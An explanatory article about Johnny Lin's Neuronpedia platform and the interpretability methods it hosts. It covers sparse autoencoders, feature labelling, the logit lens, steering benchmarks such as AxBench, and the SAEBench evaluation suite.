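# Johnny Lin, Neuronpedia and open tools for AI interpretability

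## Johnny Lin, his neuron-explaining game and his case for shared tools

Johnny Lin is a software engineer who founded Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website where people can examine what happens inside AI language models. It is for interpretability researchers, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Lin told early donors that he was no expert in the field. His main claim is that its research tools are slow and tedious to build, and that researchers would get further if they shared them.

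Lin worked on iCloud at Apple before he turned to privacy software. With Rahul Dewan, the chief executive of Duet Display, he made Confirmed VPN, an open-source service for private browsing, and then Lockdown, an iPhone firewall that 9to5Mac covered at its launch in 2019. Lockdown ran entirely on the phone and blocked connections to any site the user chose. Its code was on GitHub. They also created Openly Operated, a scheme in which a company backs its privacy claims with public source code, infrastructure records and audit trails. They sold Lockdown to Appex Group in February 2023. In Lockdown Privacy's *Lockdown 2.0* (2023), they said Lockdown had gained more than a million users because its transparency earned their trust, and admitted that a team of two had lacked the resources for the improvements the buyer was planning.

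Lin's own words only loosely support reading Neuronpedia as the same idea applied to a new subject. On the Lockdown blog, he and Dewan gave their mission as increasing "transparency in technology". But *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the 2024 post that relaunched the site for researchers, mentions the privacy apps only as part of his background. The reasons Lin gives for openness there and later are about the speed of research.

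### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation. If a neuron's activation is high on "Tuesday", "Friday" and "Sunday" and near zero on everything else, a reasonable guess is that it stands for days of the week.

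Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One of Lin's early players imagined a neuron that is active both on the letter c in the middle of a word and on the names of towns near Berlin. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern spread across many neurons. Each neuron is then part of many patterns. The patterns rarely interfere with each other because a given piece of text involves only a few concepts.

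If that is right, the thing to look for is the pattern, a direction in the model's activations, and the name for a direction that seems to stand for one concept is a feature. The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. It has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations $x$ and computes a much longer list $f$, with one number per feature:

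$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $f$ gives the strength of that feature on this token. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

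$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features active but the reconstruction less accurate. Trainers also have to limit the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_{\text{dec}}$ to match. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be understandable, but they have to check this feature by feature. An SAE can have millions of features, so people cannot do this by hand, as EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out.

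### The game

After leaving Lockdown, Lin asked 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, what he could usefully do. It put him in touch with William Saunders, who had just helped OpenAI publish a method for explaining neurons automatically. Lin had a prototype within three weeks. It was at first a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and he then turned it into a game.

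In Explain Mode, the player saw one neuron at a time, with the snippets of text that activated it most, and had to write a short explanation of what they had in common or vote for an existing one. In Dig Mode, the player checked other people's explanations and earned "bones", a currency for buying hats for the player's character and its pet. The game also had leaderboards, potions and pixel art. Lin wanted millions of people to play the game daily, like a crossword, and some of them to become interested in AI safety.

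A crossword has an answer key, and a neuron has none. To tell players how well they had done, Lin borrowed the scoring method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which the company published in May 2023. It uses one language model to explain another:

1. GPT-4, in the role of explainer, sees text on which a neuron is highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
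2. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees only the explanation and some text. It predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

In the game, the player's sentence took the place of GPT-4's in the first step. The score is a correlation coefficient. With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages:

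$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(s_t-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means no relation. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter test that OpenAI also tried, which puts the simulated activations into the model in place of the real ones and measures how much its output changes. That test costs far more to run, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation. Each correlation score cost Lin about 24 cents, which he at first paid himself, and he limited players to three new explanations a day and later ten.

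By the end of the beta, players had written more than 3,000 explanations, and over half of them scored above GPT-4's for the same neuron. The final count, in Lin (2025), *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, was over 10,000 from users, half of them better than GPT-4's. (An earlier progress update from Lin, on the funding site Manifund, has about 20,000 explanations, but he did not break that total down by author.)

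GPT-4's explanations were not hard to beat, though. OpenAI itself reported that the vast majority of them scored poorly and that human ones were better. About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an outside test of OpenAI's explanations. Players in the early beta also had advantages, since they could read the existing explanation before writing their own and skip a neuron that baffled them. The result is decent evidence that amateurs can improve on GPT-4's first attempt at a label, but much weaker evidence that they understood the neurons, because of how explanations were scored.

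Lin gave the clearest example of the problem himself. Suppose a neuron's top twenty activations all fall on the word "cat", in fragments such as "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a color before it". Yet "the word 'cat'" will often score higher. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the simulator, on reading about colours, gives the colour word some activation too:

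| | blue | cat | sat | my | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated from "cat with a color before it" | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first three tokens alone, the vague explanation scores a perfect 1.00 and the accurate one 0.92. Adding "my cat slept", which doesn't activate the neuron, lowers the vague explanation's score to 0.63 and leaves the accurate one's at 0.92. But Lin's game scored explanations on the neuron's top known activating text, which wouldn't include "my cat slept".

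OpenAI's team had already run into this. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later described the problem more generally, with the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" has high recall, meaning it catches nearly every real case, but low precision, because it also catches many false ones. Simulation scoring favours recall. Replacing the simulator with human judges does not fix this if they look only at the strongest examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that such crowdsourced judging measures only recall.

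Lin listed three possible fixes: a scoring model of his own that paid attention to context, scores from players through Dig Mode, and simple pattern-matching rules. He had finished none of them when he wrote the list. How to score explanations is still unsettled. Atkinson and Feucht relay the criticism that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague, and that predicting activations is too weak a test unless researchers also intervene in the model. Even so, two 2026 papers used the correlation score. *NeuronScope* presents a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports in its subtitle that "pipeline choices dominate" the variance in such scores.

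Lin closed the game in early 2024. He has since called it interesting but "not the most impactful use of an interpretability platform", because it served one part of one research question. He had also found it hard to make a satisfying game out of puzzles with no right answer, and researchers who tried the beta had told him that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Lin had listed that possibility, along with a bad scoring method, among the ways the project might fail. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who was training SAEs on GPT-2 Small, persuaded him to serve researchers instead, and the site switched from neurons to SAE features. It now includes neurons again, as one dataset among many. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the current guide to the site, gives their number as 8.6 million, across ten models.

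### The case for shared tools

Lin argues for shared tools in the 2024 announcement, which names Bloom as his partner on direction and product, and in the open-source post of March 2025. He starts from the premise that interpretability is an unsolved problem, and he thinks anyone who denies this is misinformed or has something to sell. New models keep arriving before researchers have understood the old ones.

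The second premise is about safety. Lin sees no benefit in assuming that advanced AI will be "naturally aligned", meaning good for people without anyone having to make it so, and he thinks this is unlikely to hold for every system in every situation. If researchers understand models before those models become powerful, they have a better chance of correcting them.

Lin writes that if Neuronpedia raises the probability of a good outcome by even 0.01%, the expected value is a great many lives. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.01% is weak because Lin offers it as an illustration and doesn't estimate what Neuronpedia actually contributes. Any project with a plausible story about AI risk could claim the same figure,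 so it doesn't help a donor choose between projects. The argument also assumes that Neuronpedia's effect is positive.

That last assumption is open to challenge, because knowledge of a model's internals can help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. In *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Lin and Bloom judged that the benefits of work on SAEs outweighed the risks, but said they did not assume this would always be true. They planned to consult other researchers before being the first to publish a technique. The plan is sensible for new methods, but it does not cover what strangers do with tools already on the site, and the 2025 open-source licence puts almost no limit on that. In his 2025 post, Lin does not return to the subject, and he welcomes applied projects "both safety-related and not". In practice, the danger is limited because the tools work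 on open-weight models, which anyone can already download and examine.

The same announcement includes the disclaimer that Neuronpedia "is not an AI safety organization", which is odd given the "AI safety game" of 2023 and the mention of lives in 2025. Lin and Bloom explained that they were testing a narrower idea, that the site could speed up valuable research, and that they might become more ambitious later. This seems an accurate description of what they knew in 2024. They did not claim to know whether faster research on SAEs would make anybody safer.

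To explain why sharing should speed up research, Lin and Bloom pointed to biology, where scientists rely on large shared databases of genetic and protein data, and suggested that the study of neural networks might benefit from something similar. Researchers were training SAEs in different places and keeping the results in incompatible formats. On a common site they could search one another's features, test them on new text and link to them in a paper. The analogy is fair on this point, but data about language models is less stable. The human genome changes very little over decades, so a database of it stays useful, while a language model may be out of date within a year. Two SAEs with different settings will also divide the same model into different features.

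Lin and Bloom partly conceded this. They expected some of their tools to be useful only until researchers had settled a particular hypothesis, and wrote that Neuronpedia was doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete". This aim, which a genome database does not have, makes the project more like a workshop, where the value lies in the people who keep building rather than in the stored data.

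Lin's team was small, and until 2025 each research group that wanted its method on Neuronpedia had to go through it. When the team added AxBench, a Stanford benchmark of ways to steer a model's output, every user gained a way to search for "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features. But Lin wrote that such collaborations "don't scale well", because they had to wait for his engineers and for long exchanges with the researchers to check that everything was right. If the code were open, researchers could write the technical part themselves, and his team could provide the interface and hosting.

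### The release, and who does the work

So the team put most new features on hold for two months, cleaned up the code and released it on 31 March 2025. According to *Decode*, the project's donation page, the code and data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. The data, more than four terabytes from 11 models, included over 60 million features and similar objects, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Anyone could now run a private Neuronpedia on their own machines with their own models. The parts were also separable, so a group could keep the interface and connect its own system for running models, provided that system followed the published specification.

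Lin said the biggest risk was that the code would not be documented or organised well enough for outsiders to use. He expected his own team to keep doing most of the work of collaborations in the near term. There have since been signs of outside use. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded 98 forks (copies that others have made in order to change them) and 72 open issues. The issue count is hard to interpret because it may include Lin's own to-do list, which he had said he would move into the same tracker, and because GitHub's issue counts normally include proposed code changes. Without knowing how many of the 72 came from outsiders, or how long they had waited, we can't tell from the count whether Lin's team is still a bottleneck.

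Other evidence suggests that it has moved rather than disappeared. Headlines on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, include calls for contributions and a round-up of community projects in the spring of 2026, and a joint project with the MIT Media Lab that October. Yet the guide to the site describes the division of labour this way: "Researchers do research. We accelerate them by doing everything else". That offer is attractive to researchers, and it leaves the other work to Lin's team, which also produced the largest recent piece of shared code. In *Introducing* (2026), Lin released interp-engine, the software that runs models for the site and lets users read or change their activations at 34 standard points. On one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he reported more than 40 times the throughput of a common alternative. His reason was again that researchers should be able to observe the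 newest models as fast as other people use them.

The team is small enough for one departure to matter. Lin runs Neuronpedia through Decode Research, which he co-founded. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Bloom as a member of Decode, but he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Curt Tigges, who directed the science at Decode, has also left. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a donor warmly praised Lin's engineering but was somewhat worried about Tigges's exit, since he was the main person there with a research background. The donor was glad that another researcher wanted to step in.

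Neuronpedia's funding has come in short stretches. The first donation was $2,500 in July 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. A three-month grant followed, then a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs work on risks to humanity's future. Further grants came from other philanthropic funds and from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Neuronpedia now lists Anthropic among its supporters, and Anthropic is also one of its main suppliers of material. Of the nine releases featured on the home page, five come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, including a circuit tracer that Lin's team helped bring to the site, and two come from Google DeepMind. An open licence reduces the risk to users, who could keep the code and data if the grants stopped, though they would still have to pay for the computers. The licence does not affect which methods Lin works on first.

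A funding application on Manifund gives a small example of this dependence. Decode asked donors to pay for processing a set of Google DeepMind's SAEs, and Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that the application gave little detail. In the thread under Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin replied that he had left out specifics in case Google DeepMind did not want them made public. He then decided this was unnecessary, since the project was already public, and added the details.

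## The public catalogue of sparse autoencoder features

Neuronpedia's catalogue of SAE features grew out of Bloom's work on GPT-2 Small. Bloom had trained his SAEs on the model's residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, and had published them for anyone to use. Lin generated data for about the first 3,000 features in each of the 12 layers and put it on his site before telling Bloom. "I hope you don't mind", he wrote. He didn't know how to credit the work, so he named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". By March, people could browse more than 300,000 features, according to *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024).

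Lin worked full-time on the engineering and design. Anthropic had designed the page layout for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall had rebuilt it as open-source code, which Lin adopted. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first labels, which Lin and Bloom described in *Announcing Neuronpedia* as "not currently amazing".

### Reading a feature page

Neuronpedia's page for feature 16757, from Bloom's SAE at layer 2, is typical. It starts with two automatic explanations of the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated "dense and concentrated areas or objects", and GPT-4o mini generated a similar explanation that mentions urban and environmental contexts. Both summarize the texts on which the feature is most active. Those texts are the main evidence on any feature page, so a careful reader starts with them and then checks the explanations against them.

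The activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all, is 0.019%. Neuronpedia calculated this from 24,576 excerpts of web text, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The feature was active on roughly 600 of them.

The next two lists show the words whose scores the feature raises and lowers. It raises the model's score for "tracts" (0.97), "dense" (0.92), "enough" (0.86) and "packed" (0.83), and further down the list for "fog" and "jung", presumably the start of "jungle". Some of these words are close in meaning to "dense", and others often follow it. The feature lowers the scores of "skill", "porary" and a fragment of computer code, which have no obvious theme. Bloom and Lin found that the words with lowered scores are often uninterpretable.

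Users can also enter new text on the page to run the model and see the feature's activation on each token. Such tests can reveal details that a label leaves out. Bloom used one on feature 18206, from layer 8, which is often active on women's names. The feature was strongest on the second token of names that the model splits in two, such as "ole" in "Carole". It was inactive on "ole" alone but active on "Carol", which is a single token.

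Tests like this matter because the top examples are such a small and unusual sample. Feature 5943 in a set for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, now has the label "cities". Its density on Neuronpedia is 3.179%, or about 100,000 active tokens in a sample of 3.1 million. Someone who reads the top twenty examples has seen one in 5,000. City names don't make up one token in every 31 of ordinary text, so the feature must usually be active on something else. (A feature for place names in a later Google model has a Neuronpedia density of 0.239%.)

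### The logit lens

The promoted and suppressed words come from the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for reading a model's activations. Applied to an SAE feature, it is a single multiplication. Let $d$ be the feature's direction, which is its column of the SAE's decoder, and let $W_U$ be the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

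$$\ell = W_U\,d$$

The result, $\ell$, has one score per token. For example, if a model's activations were only two numbers long and $d = (2, -1)$, a row of $(1.5, -1)$ for "running" would give a score of $2 \times 1.5 + (-1) \times (-1) = 4$, so the feature would promote that token. A row of $(-1, -1)$ for "table" would give a score of $-2 + 1 = -1$.

Feature pages usually display only the ten highest and ten lowest scores. Bloom and Lin looked at the shape of the whole distribution, using three standard statistics. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far the scores spread around their mean $\mu$. The other two, for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, are

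$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Skewness is positive if a few scores are far above the rest and negative if a few are far below. Kurtosis is large if the distribution has extreme outliers on either side, and it is 3 for a bell curve. Four invented features, in a vocabulary of ten words, give an idea of what the numbers pick out:

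| Invented feature | Scores | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes one word | one of 9, nine of −1 | 2.67 | 8.11 |
| Promotes a small group | two of 4, eight of −1 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| Suppresses a small group | two of −4, eight of 1 | −1.50 | 3.25 |
| Splits the vocabulary in half | five of 2, five of −2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Bloom and Lin found features that roughly fit four kinds, and borrowed most of the names from an earlier study of GPT-2's neurons. Local context features have very high kurtosis and promote a few specific tokens, such as a closing bracket. Prediction features promote a larger class, such as numbers or one form of verb, and suppression features do the reverse. Partition features promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half. Bloom and Lin were surprised that the halves differed in whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. Feature 4467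 promotes tokens with no space in front, which is hard to see from its page but obvious from a plot of all its scores.

A researcher can learn from these statistics that a feature promotes some group of words, but not which group. To identify the group, Bloom and Lin used a test from biology that checks whether a known set of genes stands out in an experiment. The test ranks all the tokens by score and goes down the list, adding to a running total at each token in the chosen set and subtracting at each token outside it. Suppose the set in the invented vocabulary is two verbs ending in "-ing", each of which adds 1/2, while each of the other eight words subtracts 1/8. The total reaches its maximum of 1 if the verbs rank first and second, but never gets further than 0.25 from zero if they rank third and eighth.

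Bloom and Lin ran the test on the 5,000 most skewed features in layer 8. In their tests of verb forms, a feature for "-ing" verbs scored highest, and most of its apparent mistakes came from the software that compiled the set, which had counted "Viking" and "String" as verbs. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but inspection showed that it wasn't a name feature. It tended to be active on punctuation after "he" or "his", and the words it suppressed most were female ones.

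The test therefore works better for finding interesting features than for labelling them. It needs the right sets in advance, and the authors did not work out significance levels or count how many features belong to each type. The logit lens has a more basic limit because it measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, and later layers may use the feature for something else. GPT-2 Small also uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the end, so a feature that merely records the word "dense" will appear to promote it. *Query Lens*, a method from 2026, adds the indirect effects that pass through later parts of the model.

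### Gemma Scope

GPT-2 Small was five years old by then, and few people were interested in the model itself. Later in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which added SAEs for the much more capable Gemma 2 models to the catalogue. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations in the process, and the SAEs had hundreds of billions of parameters in total. Few academic groups could have paid for this. DeepMind published the parameters, and Neuronpedia provided an introductory demo, the feature pages and the labels.

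The two organisations repeated the arrangement on a larger scale with Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025. It covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The main SAEs each have between about 16,000 and a million features. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one model, recommends the mid-sized SAEs and refers readers to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features each size contains.

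*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia's part of the work was to provide pages for more than 64 million features across ten models. Some of these features come from transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate what a layer computes. On 28 January 2026 the team was still uploading pages and labels for some of the models, and it hoped to finish by 14 February, eight weeks after the announcement. Researchers could download the SAEs in the meantime.

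### Search and automatic labels

Neuronpedia has 64 million pages, too many to browse, so most people reach a feature through search. The site offers two kinds. One compares the meaning of a query with the features' labels, so a search for "dishonesty" could find a feature labelled "lies". The other runs a text of the user's choice through the model and returns the features that were most active. A later version of this second search lists the top features for each token separately and can filter out those that are active too often to be informative. Search by meaning is quicker but, unlike search by text, is affected by mistakes in the labels. Programs can also query the site directly. In 2024 Lin asked one researcher not to send 100,000 of these requests in a loop. By June 2025 the site was handling 100,000 a day.

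That month Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a new way to write the labels, called np_max-act-logits. The site's main method until then was based on OpenAI's, which works only from the top activating texts. Lin's method gives the explaining model:

- the token on which the feature is most active in each text, with 24 tokens of text around it;
- a separate list of the tokens that come immediately afterwards;
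- the ten words that the feature promotes most, from the logit lens.

It also tells the model to be brief and gives examples of padding to avoid. Neuronpedia describes the method as an attempt to replicate the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs.

The first feature Lin used as an example was one that the new method labelled "Cities". The old method had described it as "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". The new method based its label on the words the feature promotes, which are Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney and other cities. For the second feature, the old method had given "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new method labelled it "say 8" because the next token in every example was the number 8. The promoted words were unrelated to 8, so the new method found the pattern in the list of following tokens.

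"Say 8" is a clear improvement. "Cities" is more doubtful, given that the feature is active on 3% of all tokens. The new label describes the feature's effect on the output, while the clumsier old label may better describe when the feature is active. Lin acknowledged that the method might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it is designed for brevity and often works from lists of words without their context, but he said he had not yet found a case of this. He gave a handful of examples as evidence, with no scores for the two methods over a large sample.

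Other labels on Neuronpedia are less convincing. Two language models using the new method labelled the same Gemma feature "con" and "science/tech". The sample text contains "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population, so each label describes a different aspect of it. Another feature has the old label "phrases describing a physical reaction to horror" and the new label "in". The words it promotes most are eighteenth-century spellings such as "uſed" and "myſelf", which neither label mentions, and nobody has scored either label. A label can also leave out the direction of the effect. According to the logit lens, one feature labelled "city" suppresses the word "city" and its German, Polish, Spanish and Russian equivalents, though the logit lens is less reliable for a feature this early in the model.

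### Steering, and the argument over AxBench

A more direct way to find out what a feature does is to turn it up and read what the model writes. This is steering. If $x$ is the model's activations at some layer and $d$ is the feature's direction, the simplest version adds a multiple of one to the other:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d$$

A second version, clamping, sets the feature's activation $f$ to a chosen value $c$, so $x' = x + (c - f)\,d$. Addition makes the same change at every token, while clamping makes a larger change where the feature was weak. On Neuronpedia, a user picks a feature and a strength and compares the answers with and without steering. In one experiment, researchers turned up an "alcohol" feature and asked Gemma 2 9B for the French for "good evening". The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

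Successful steering is good evidence for a label because it tests what the feature causes, not just what it accompanies. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring up a given concept. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope and had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. The "Bonsoir" answer got 2, 2 and 1, so its overall score is $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5$.

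Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, scored 0.615. SAEs scored far lower, at 0.165. They also scored somewhat lower than difference-in-means (0.239), which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as the direction. SAEs did beat several other simple methods.

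Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the test partly measured the quality of Neuronpedia's labels. The labels often described single words and missed more abstract ideas, and if a label is wrong, steering with its feature will fail however good the SAE is. So they also tried using labelled examples of each concept to choose features. This raised the SAEs' score on a standard measure of concept detection from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

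Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, have a plausible explanation. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. When they turned up a feature that responds to "primary", the model eventually wrote "school school school". A feature for hair, which acts on the output, produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. To tell the two kinds apart, they turn a feature up strongly after the words "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote, according to the logit lens, become likely. They then discard features that fail. These are the results for the larger model, Gemma 2 9B:

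| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, best filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own unfiltered SAEs scored well above the ones in AxBench, and the filter improved on their unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. Filtering also makes the task easier by dropping the concepts that have no good feature, which doesn't help a user who wants one of those concepts. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the filter may not help at all. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents a different filter, which beat unfiltered SAEs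 by 23.2% and Arad and colleagues' filter by 30.5%, on a measure that averages over how many concepts the filter keeps. Those figures imply that the older filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed poor steering on the features' labels. They matched features to the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of using Neuronpedia's labels. On several forums, steering came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA. They claim in their subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better, and the comparison with LoRA is loose because AxBench used other concepts and layers. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. They did show that better labels help. They also pointed out that AxBench had used Gemma Scope's less sparse SAEs because Neuronpedia had labelled those, a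 side effect of having one main catalogue.

AxBench probably underestimated SAEs, but none of its critics has made them a better way to control a model than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think its value is in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is true.

### Neurons again

The catalogue includes 8.6 million neurons, with explanations that Neuronpedia credits to community researchers. Two findings from the autumn of 2026 make these neurons more interesting than they would have seemed in 2024, when they would have looked like remnants of the game. In October Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire and a co-author of the OpenAI paper that gave the game its scoring method, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons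 in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Anthropic's finding is the weaker of the two, because a neuron could still mean one thing in one text and something else in another. Cammarata's estimate is for a single model. Neither finding rules out that a concept is spread over many neurons, which was the other reason for training SAEs. But neurons are part of the model, so nobody has to train anything to find them, and they involve no reconstruction error. If most neurons have one main function, a neuron page could be as useful as an SAE feature page and far easier to make.

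## SAEBench and whether its measurements can be trusted

Unlike a neuron, an SAE depends on the choices of whoever trains it. By the end of 2024 researchers had proposed at least nine variations on the basic design. They had no good way to choose between them, because nobody knows which features a language model has. Researchers can test an image classifier on labelled photographs, but they have no such labels for the inside of a language model.

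Researchers therefore compared SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, the two quantities that training already optimises. If a new design rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of active features, they counted it as an improvement. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case where this fails. An SAE with unlimited features could keep a separate feature for every possible list of activations. It would reconstruct them all perfectly with one active feature at a time, but a researcher would learn nothing from it.

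SAEBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, scores SAEs on eight measures. To try it out, the team trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project and chose the measures with Neel Nanda and Samuel Marks. Lin is one of five equal first authors. According to the paper's note on contributions, he helped build and maintain the infrastructure, ran the evaluations with Karvonen and Rager, and made the browser on Neuronpedia where anyone can plot the results.

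### How the measures work

The eight measures fall into four groups: reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement, which means keeping separate concepts in separate features.

To measure reconstruction, SAEBench replaces the model's activations with the SAE's version and checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the result is as bad as replacing the activations with zeros. To measure interpretability, SAEBench uses a simpler version of OpenAI's scoring method, in which the second language model only has to predict which of fourteen texts activate the feature. Ten of these texts are random, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, and a score of 0.82 is only about 0.11 higher.

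SAEBench measures concept detection in two ways. One, sparse probing, might test for the concept "this text is in French". A program finds the feature whose average activation differs most between French texts and others, then trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. If the classifier is accurate, the SAE has captured the concept in a single feature.

The other measure tests for feature absorption, a fault that the pressure for sparsity causes. The *SAEBench* post on Neuronpedia (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature might then be active on 95% of S words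 and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who read its page on Neuronpedia would see S words in all the top examples and have no reason to suspect the gaps.

To measure absorption, SAEBench first trains a classifier to find the "starts with S" direction in the model itself. Let $M$ be the amount of that direction that the general feature supplies on a given token, and $A$ the amount that other features supply in its place:

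$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If $M = 2$ and $A = 8$ on "short", absorption is 0.8. SAEBench averages this over many tokens and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher scores are better.

The disentanglement measures all involve changing some features and checking what else changes. In RAVEL, which other researchers had devised, a program copies selected feature activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the SAE separates concepts well, the model will place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

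Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that learns to tell professors from nurses on data where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It partly learns to detect gender. SAEBench sets the features most associated with gender to zero, then tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{ideal accuracy} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

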